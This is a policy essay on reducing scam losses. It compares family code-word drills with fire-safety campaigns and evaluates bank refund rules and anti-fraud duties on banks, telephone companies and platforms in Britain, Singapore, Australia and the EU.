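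FEMA found that drills were nearly as common as plans in areas at high risk of earthquakes, where 23% of people had made an earthquake plan in the past year and 16% had practised drills or emergency habits. For hurricanes, the figures were 39% and 19%. Organised events like ShakeOut may partly explain the difference. An earthquake drill also takes only a minute, whereas practising for a hurricane could mean driving out of town.

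The evidence for using schoolchildren as messengers is indirect. Ballesteros and Kresnow found that 57% of homes with children under 15 had a fire escape plan, compared with 49% of other homes. They suggest that children may bring fire-safety lessons home, but also that parents may be more concerned about safety. In the Liberty Mutual survey, 88% of parents said their children had taken part in a fire drill at school, but only 28% of families had held one at home. School drills don't lead most families to hold their own, so a school that wants families to make a plan has to assign one. FEMA and the Red Cross do this with an activity book, *Prepare with Pedro*, which encourages children to help their families make a plan. Teachers could easily count how many families finished the task.

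### Giving away, fitting and requiring smoke alarms

American households have adopted smoke alarms more readily than escape plans. Between 1994 and the 2001–03 survey, the share of homes reporting a smoke alarm rose from 91% to 95%, while the share with an escape plan fell from 60% to 52%. Ballesteros and Kresnow point out that people install an alarm once but have to keep remembering to test it and practise an escape. A working alarm cuts the risk of dying in a home fire by roughly half.

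Giving out free smoke alarms did not reduce fire injuries in a randomised trial in inner London, published in 2002, mainly because few households had installed the alarms or kept them working. Carolyn DiGuiseppi and colleagues gave out about 20,000 alarms and fitted them only for people who asked.

Programmes that send someone to fit the alarm work better. *Changes in smoke alarm coverage following two fire department home visiting programs* followed 672 American homes. Just after the visit, 91% had working alarms on every level, and six months later 76% did. Coverage fell at about the same rate under an enhanced version of the programme as under the standard one. The alarms had long-life batteries or mains wiring, so flat batteries are unlikely to explain the loss. People had presumably taken some of the alarms down, which suggests that even a device its owner doesn't have to remember to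 use can fail if it annoys them.

*Community Fire Risk Reduction* evaluates HomeSafe, a Canadian programme that reached 120,349 households over 12 years. In its first stage, fires fell by 64% after firefighters visited, compared with 15% in a control group. Information packs and door hangers had no effect on fire rates. An alarm can't stop a fire from starting, so the drop may have come from the firefighters' advice, or from early warnings that let people put out small fires without calling for help. Households that welcomed a visit may also have been more careful than the rest.

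The number of lives reportedly saved by the largest installation campaign is hard to believe. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Red Cross has installed nearly 3.2 million free alarms since 2014, served 3.4 million people and saved 2,479 lives. About seven Americans a day die in home fires. At that rate, 3.4 million people would suffer about 26 deaths a year, or some 300 over twelve years, even if the campaign had reached them all at the start. The Red Cross chooses neighbourhoods with a higher risk, but their risk is very unlikely to be eight times the average. The total probably counts everyone who got out of a home where one of its alarms sounded, many of whom would have survived anyway.

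Building codes avoid having to persuade each household, but rules for new homes spread slowly because people go on living in old ones. The NFPA's *The Case for Fire Sprinklers in One- and Two-Family Dwellings* (2014) says that model codes now require sprinklers in new houses, and that sprinklers cut the risk of dying in a reported fire by about 80%. Yet of roughly 372,000 home fires a year between 2006 and 2010, about 350,000 were in homes without automatic extinguishing equipment. A rule for new telephones would reach most people much sooner, because phones are replaced far more often than houses.

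### Rehearsing a code word

If the 27% of Canadians who say they have a code word rehearse it as often as Americans with an escape plan practise theirs, about 12% of Canadians have ever rehearsed one and 4% do so every six months. This is only an analogy, and practising a code word takes less effort than getting everyone out of the house.

The Los Angeles trial is the best evidence that group meetings can lead families to agree on a plan, though it tested communication plans, not code words. Organisers couldn't do this for a whole country, because reaching 270 million American adults in groups of ten would take 27 million meetings. They could start with older people who already meet at a church, a club or a retirement home, and have each one ring a relative during the session.

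The case for rehearsal also depends on analogy, since none of these studies shows that families who practised escaped more often. But a drill takes only a phone call. The family should practise asking for the agreed word as well as remembering it, because a quiz over dinner tests only memory. In a drill, a daughter would ring her mother unexpectedly and say she needed money, and her mother would have to ask for the word before agreeing to anything.

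Schools could set this as homework, as LaRubbio and colleagues' proposal for lessons about deepfake scams suggests. The task should involve grandparents, who often live elsewhere and would otherwise miss a conversation held at home. A yearly practice day like ShakeOut would also give adults an excuse to raise the subject. Fraudsters would know the date and might ring families pretending to practise, so families would still have to follow the rule of never giving the code word to someone who rings them. The school lessons are untested, and a practice day for code words seems to be too.

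The smoke-alarm studies suggest that setting up a phone's built-in protections for people would work better than telling them how to do it. A shop assistant could switch on call screening for a customer at the counter, and the network could check six months later whether it was still on. It is unknown whether phone owners would keep it on any longer than householders kept their alarms up.

Unlike a fire drill, a code-word drill also has to include practice in resisting persuasion. A fraudster who doesn't know the word may claim that he has hit his head and can't remember it. A daughter running the drill with her mother should try that excuse, so that her mother practises hanging up and ringing her back.

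## Making banks, telephone companies and platforms responsible for scams

If a mother fell for a call from a fake bank official, she would probably send the money herself. This is authorised payment fraud, and in most countries she would bear the loss. If a thief instead used her stolen password to empty the account, the payment would be unauthorised, and the law in many countries would make the bank refund it unless she was badly at fault.

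### Why victims bore the loss

A bank's basic legal duty is to carry out its customer's instructions. Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer who lost £700,000 to a scam, sued the bank for failing to stop her payments. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays had no duty to question a clear instruction from the customer herself. The rule protects people from banks that second-guess them, but it also gave banks little financial reason to notice when a criminal was directing a customer.

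A bank that has to refund the loss from a scam has a reason to prevent it. The bank can build checks into its app that customers would never set up, and it sees thousands of frauds a year, while each customer may see one in a lifetime. Seers, reporting for Reuters in June 2026, described Britain as still the only country that obliges banks to refund authorised payment fraud.

### Checking the name on the account

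Until 2020, British banks ignored the name a customer typed when making a transfer and used only the account number and sort code. A fraudster could tell a victim to pay "HMRC" and give the number of an account he controlled. With Confirmation of Payee, the customer's bank checks the name and number with the receiving bank before making the payment, and the app shows whether the name matches, closely matches (with the correct name) or does not match. The largest banks introduced it in 2020, and nearly all British transfers now go through it.

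The check doesn't require the customer to remember anything or suspect anyone, so it avoids most of the steps at which people fail to use a code word. It still depends on what she does when the names don't match. A fraudster can tell her in advance that the "secure account" is in a colleague's name, much as he can persuade her to ignore a payment warning. The check also can't help when she knows whom she is paying and that person is the fraudster, as with a seller who never sends the goods.

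The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, distinguishes two types of fraud: those that divert a payment to an impostor and those in which the payee is dishonest. Losses to the two have moved in opposite directions.

| Type of authorised fraud | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor poses as bank or police | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Impostor poses as another organisation | £77.5m | £57.3m | £36.9m |
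| Impostor poses as the victim's boss | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| False invoice or changed account details | £56.7m | £50.3m | £41.3m |
| Dishonest seller, investment, romance or advance fee | £298.8m | £261.5m | £437.2m |

Losses to scammers posing as banks or the police fell by 60% in four years, and the number of cases fell from 29,406 to 6,016. Voice cloning was becoming cheap over the same period, so it has not yet caused a visible rise in bank impersonation in Britain. But the table has no obvious category for calls from scammers posing as a relative, and those losses may be spread among the other categories.

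UK Finance thinks advertising and payment warnings probably caused the fall. Confirmation of Payee and a voluntary refund scheme also began shortly before the fall, and the figures don't show how much each measure contributed. About 70% of the fall had happened by 2023, before refunds became compulsory, so compulsory refunds can't have caused most of it.

### How the British refund works

From 2019, banks could sign a voluntary code on refunding scam victims, and by 2022 it covered about 90% of relevant payments. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded 17%.

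Refunds for scam victims became compulsory in Britain on 7 October 2024, covering consumers, very small businesses and charities. If a caller posing as a bank persuades a woman to transfer £5,000 to another British account, her bank normally has five business days to refund her after she reports it. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, so she gets at least £4,900. Her bank then recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The receiving bank, which previously had little to lose by letting a criminal open an account, may now lose money on every such account.

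The bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, which means something much more serious than ordinary carelessness. It must consider whether she paid attention to warnings, reported the fraud promptly, answered its questions and agreed to involve the police. It can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.

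Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics found that over 99% of eligible claims and 95% of the money fall within the cap, so the cap affects few people, though some of them lose their life savings. The rule also excludes payments abroad. Philipp's case helped to inspire the rule, but it would not have refunded her because her money went to the United Arab Emirates.

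### What share of the money comes back

Official statements differ on the share of lost money that victims got back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88%, or £316 million, in the first 18 months of the reimbursement rule. Its July statement on the evaluation, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, gives 97% for in-scope claims. Frontier Economics found 65%, up from 54% before the rule.

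The last figure is the most useful to someone wondering what would happen if they were tricked. The 88% covers only the claims that banks accepted as eligible, which were 301,500 of about 438,300. Some of the rest were disputes over poor-quality goods rather than fraud, but others were real frauds in which the money went somewhere the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics divided refunds by nearly all confirmed losses on domestic transfers, eligible or not.

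A victim's chances of a refund also depend on the bank. Refunds ranged from 21% of losses at one firm to 94% at another, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception. The share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms. The regulator plans to consult on more consistent treatment before the end of 2026.

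### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimates that fraud losses on domestic transfers were 21% lower in the first year of compulsory refunds than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. UK Finance reports that losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Both can be right, because Frontier Economics dates each fraud by when the victim paid and UK Finance by when the bank closed the case. Investment frauds take about 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the refund rule took effect.

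The delay doesn't explain everything. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that losses to authorised fraud rose 22% year on year to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while cases rose 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within weeks because nothing arrives. The evaluation covers frauds only up to September 2025, so some of the improvement it found may already have gone. Comparing the half-year with the 2025 total suggests that losses jumped in the second half of 2025 and have been roughly level since.

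The best evidence that the rule worked comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of the worst five had been receiving at least 25 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best firms. That gap is too large to be explained by bad luck, which would have tended to even out without the rule. The worst five also faced the largest new bills, so they had the strongest reason to cut fraud. However, the rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group that could confirm its effect. The regulator's claim that the whole £73 million was "due to the policy" goes further than its own evaluators did.

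Some fraud also moved to payments outside the rule. Consumers' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though cryptocurrency fraud was already growing.

Frontier Economics sets the £73 million saving against £44–56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. It then adds £18 million for frauds not yet reported and subtracts the £39 million rise in fraud abroad, in case the rule caused all of it:

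£73m + £18m − £39m − (£44m to £56m) = −£4m to £8m

Under these cautious assumptions, the rule roughly breaks even financially. This calculation leaves out the distress avoided by preventing about 34,800 cases a year. It also doesn't count refunds as a benefit, because they only move losses from victims to banks, although this is still worthwhile because £5,000 matters far more to a pensioner than to a bank.

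Banks' total refund bill didn't rise, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount. For every 100 lost to scams before, they refunded 54. Losses then fell to 79, and banks refunded 65% of that, or about 51. The effect varied widely between firms, and for one of them the extra refunds came to 2.6% of revenue.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Banks have argued that people who expect a refund will take less care, an effect economists call moral hazard. Consumer groups reply that nobody chooses to be deceived by a skilled fraudster. In response to one of UK Finance's half-year fraud reports, Which? urged the regulator not to "give in to industry pressure" to weaken consumers' protection.

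The regulator's main evidence is that banks reject only about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and that this share has fallen recently. But banks told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rate may only reflect that difficulty. False claims seem rare, at 0.5% of the value of claims, but this figure leaves out any that banks didn't detect.

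People's ignorance of the rule is better evidence, because a refund they have never heard of can't make them reckless. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and half of victims didn't ask for their money back. This argument will weaken as the rule becomes better known, so the first year's results can't show whether refunds will make people reckless later.

UK Finance's figures allow another rough test. If refunds make people careless, losses should grow fastest in the types of fraud where victims are most likely to get their money back.

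| Type of fraud | Share of losses returned, 2025 | Change in losses, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bank or police | 80% | −18% |
| Other fake organisation | 80% | −1% |
| Purchase | 78% | +20% |
| Romance | 67% | +23% |
| Advance fee | 60% | +65% |
| Investment | 48% | +40% |
| False invoice | 48% | −4% |
| Fake boss | 20% | −53% |

The pattern doesn't fit the banks' argument that refunds make people less careful. Losses fell in the two types of scam with the highest refunds and grew fastest in types where victims recovered much less. Eight categories over one year are weak evidence, and reporting delays inflate the figure for investment scams, but if refunds made people much less careful, the effect should be visible here.

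Moral hazard is most plausible for purchases. Someone tempted by a half-price phone from a stranger can weigh the risk, and may take it if the bank will pay. The share of purchase losses that victims recovered rose from 62% to 78% in 2025, while losses rose by a fifth. The excess is meant to discourage people from taking such risks, and could cost the buyer about 15% of the loss on the average purchase scam of £671. But a woman who believes she is moving her savings away from a thief doesn't think she is taking a risk, so making her bear the loss would punish her without making her more careful.

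That is consistent with what Japanese police found, since victims there were as familiar with "it's me" fraud as the people who escaped it. It is also a good reason to treat victims of impersonation more generously than people who made bad bargains. A bank could test whether knowing about refunds makes customers less careful by telling a random half about their right to a refund and counting how many in each half later ignored its warnings.

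### Making telephone companies and platforms pay

In Britain only payment firms pay for refunds, though most frauds begin elsewhere. UK Finance traces 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 to online sources and 17% to telephone networks, but the telephone cases were larger and made up 28% of losses. The banks want technology and telephone companies to contribute. This would benefit the banks, but their argument is reasonable, because a bank sees only the last few minutes of a fraud that may have begun weeks earlier with an advertisement or a call from a false number.

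Other governments have divided responsibility differently.

| | Banks | Telephone companies | Platforms | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refund most domestic victims, split equally between the two banks | No share of refunds | No share of refunds | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | Pay for some phishing losses if they neglected set duties | Pay if the banks complied and they did not | Outside the scheme, but police can order action | In force since December 2024 |
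| Australia | Prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Same general duties | Same general duties | Law passed in February 2025; duties phased in by industry |
| European Union | Refund victims of callers posing as their bank | Cooperate with banks against fraud | Repay banks if they ignored reports of fraudulent content | Text agreed in November 2025; not yet applicable |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework assigns scam losses according to whether banks and telephone companies met a list of duties. A bank must, among other things, wait 12 hours after someone sets up its security token on a new device before allowing risky changes, alert customers to payments immediately, and let them freeze their accounts at any hour. Telephone companies must block texts that use a sender's name without authorisation and filter out known malicious links. If the bank neglected a duty, it bears the whole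 loss. If the bank complied but the telephone company did not, the telephone company bears the loss. If both complied, the victim bears it.

Singapore's scheme gives firms a checklist, so they know exactly what they have to do, and a telephone company may have to pay, which never happens in Britain. But the scheme covers only unauthorised payments that follow phishing, and victims made the transfers themselves in about four-fifths of the scams reported to Singapore's police in 2024. The scheme also gives firms no reason to go beyond the checklist, whereas a British bank saves money by stopping any fraud it would have to refund.

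Singapore deals with platforms through a separate law on online crime. In September 2025, police used it to order Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated government officials. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply.

Singapore's government also offers ScamShield, a free app that blocks calls from known scam numbers and lets people check a suspicious number, message or link. Since 2024, anyone unsure about a call has also been able to ring the ScamShield helpline on 1799, day or night. Britain's 159 line connects people only to their bank, whereas 1799 staff also advise on calls from someone claiming to be a tax officer or a grandson. The helpline is especially useful to people with no relative to consult. The app has been downloaded over a million times in a country of about six million people, but downloads don't show how many people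 use it.

Reported scam losses in Singapore reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2025 they were S$456 million, about 13% less than in the first half of 2024. The government had introduced several measures within months of each other, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework gives banks, telephone companies and platforms the same general duties to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams and to respond to complaints. A firm that fails badly can be fined about A$50 million or more. Victims have no automatic right to a refund. They must complain, and they get compensation only if a firm broke its duties. That could be hard to establish when a scam ran through a social network, a telephone company and two banks. The government planned to bring industries under the law in stages from 2026. Reported losses had already fallen from A$3.1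 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, so a further fall would not be enough to show that the law is working.

The EU's payment services regulation covers fewer kinds of impersonation than Britain's rule. If a caller poses as the customer's own bank, the bank must refund the whole loss, provided the customer tells the bank and the police and was not grossly negligent. Losses to a caller posing as a police officer or the customer's son would not be covered. Banks must also check payees' names, which an earlier law already requires in the euro area, and become liable if they lack proper fraud controls.

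The boldest part lets a bank that refunded a victim recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This gives banks, which have lawyers and records, a reason to pursue platforms on everyone's behalf. The rule will do little about telephone calls. Such measures are clearly needed, since payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024 and customers bore about 85% of the losses on bank transfers, according to the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority.

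### Delayed payments and lost autonomy

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In Singapore, the main retail banks agreed in 2025 to hold or reject transfers that would quickly drain more than half of a large account. Unlike a warning, a delay works even if the fraudster has told the customer what to click. It gives the customer time to calm down, mention the payment to someone, or check with the relative the fraudster impersonated.

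Most of the customers a bank delays will be making legitimate payments. Frontier Economics puts authorised fraud at £116 in every £1 million of British transfers. Suppose a bank holds the most suspicious 1% of the money and catches half of the fraud. For every £1 million sent, it would hold £10,000, of which £58 would be fraudulent. It would therefore delay about £171 of legitimate payments for each £1 of fraud. Some of the customers affected would be trying to complete a house purchase or pay a builder before he left the site.

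The evaluation found that extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that the use of bank transfers kept rising each year. It didn't estimate the cost of the inconvenience, but the regulator had predicted beforehand that delays and other friction would cost consumers £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that from the main estimate of the net benefit gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

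Bank staff can sometimes protect a customer better than a payment delay can. The Banking Protocol trains British branch staff to spot customers who may be under a fraudster's influence and to call the police. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. While the roofers waited outside in a van, a member of staff called the police, who arrested them. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. But only about 1% of authorised fraud payments now go through a branch, compared with nearly 80% through mobile apps, so most victims never deal with trained branch staff.

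Singapore went further in July 2025, when its police gained the power to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. A restriction lasts 30 days and can be extended up to five times. It stops transfers and new credit, but the police can let the person withdraw money for living expenses. They are supposed to use the power only after officers and family have tried and failed to persuade the person.

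The argument for the power is that a deceived person isn't choosing freely. A woman who thinks she is helping the police protect her savings wants to keep the money, and the order does more to help her keep it than following her instruction would. The argument against it is that officials will sometimes be wrong, and that adults are entitled to make investments or send money to lovers even if the police disapprove. The person can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police, who runs the force that made the order. Since an order can last six months, an independent appeal would be a better safeguard.

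The power also creates a problem, because a real officer's call about a restriction order would sound much like a fake one, as do the calls that Japanese police now make to people who have paid into fraudsters' accounts.

### Public support

Older Americans strongly support making companies do more about scams. In March 2026, AARP asked 1,032 people aged 50 and over how important various measures were.

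| Measure | Said it was important |
|---|---|
| Social media companies must find and remove scam advertisements | 98% |
| Phone companies must use better technology to block scam calls and texts | 98% |
| Banks and payment apps must stop suspicious payments and warn customers | 97% |
| Stronger protection against fraud with gift cards | 93% |
| A government fund to help return stolen money when it has been recovered | 82% |

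Support was high in both parties, but almost anyone will call a protection important if the question doesn't mention a drawback, so 98% agreement doesn't help a government choose between measures. AARP didn't ask whether people would accept held payments, higher bank charges or blocked calls from their doctor. Scotiabank came closer to asking about these trade-offs, and 71% of Canadians said banks should have more time to process payments, though it is easier to support a delay in a survey than to accept one while waiting for a house purchase to go through.

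### What these rules miss

Deborah Del Mastro would have got nothing back under any of these refund rules, because she and her husband sent money from shops, at least some of it to Mexico, and no fraudster posed as their bank. A British victim who hands cash to a courier, reads out the numbers on a gift card or sends cryptocurrency from her own wallet would get nothing back either. As a country protects bank transfers better, criminals have more reason to ask for other forms of payment.

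The obvious next step is to extend such duties to shops that sell gift cards and money transfers, since a clerk can question the customer and a company can cap or delay a large first payment. Cryptocurrency is harder to cover because a victim often sends money from her bank to an exchange account in her own name, which looks like an ordinary investment, and then on to the fraudster. Neither the bank nor the exchange sees both transfers, and once the coins reach the fraudster's wallet, there may be no company that can return them.

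Refund rules also don't address impersonation that isn't aimed at money, such as using a cloned voice to obtain a password, ruin someone's reputation or mislead voters, because there is no payment for a bank to stop. A regulator can still hold the companies that carry the calls responsible. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network with the highest grade of caller verification, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers properly in future.
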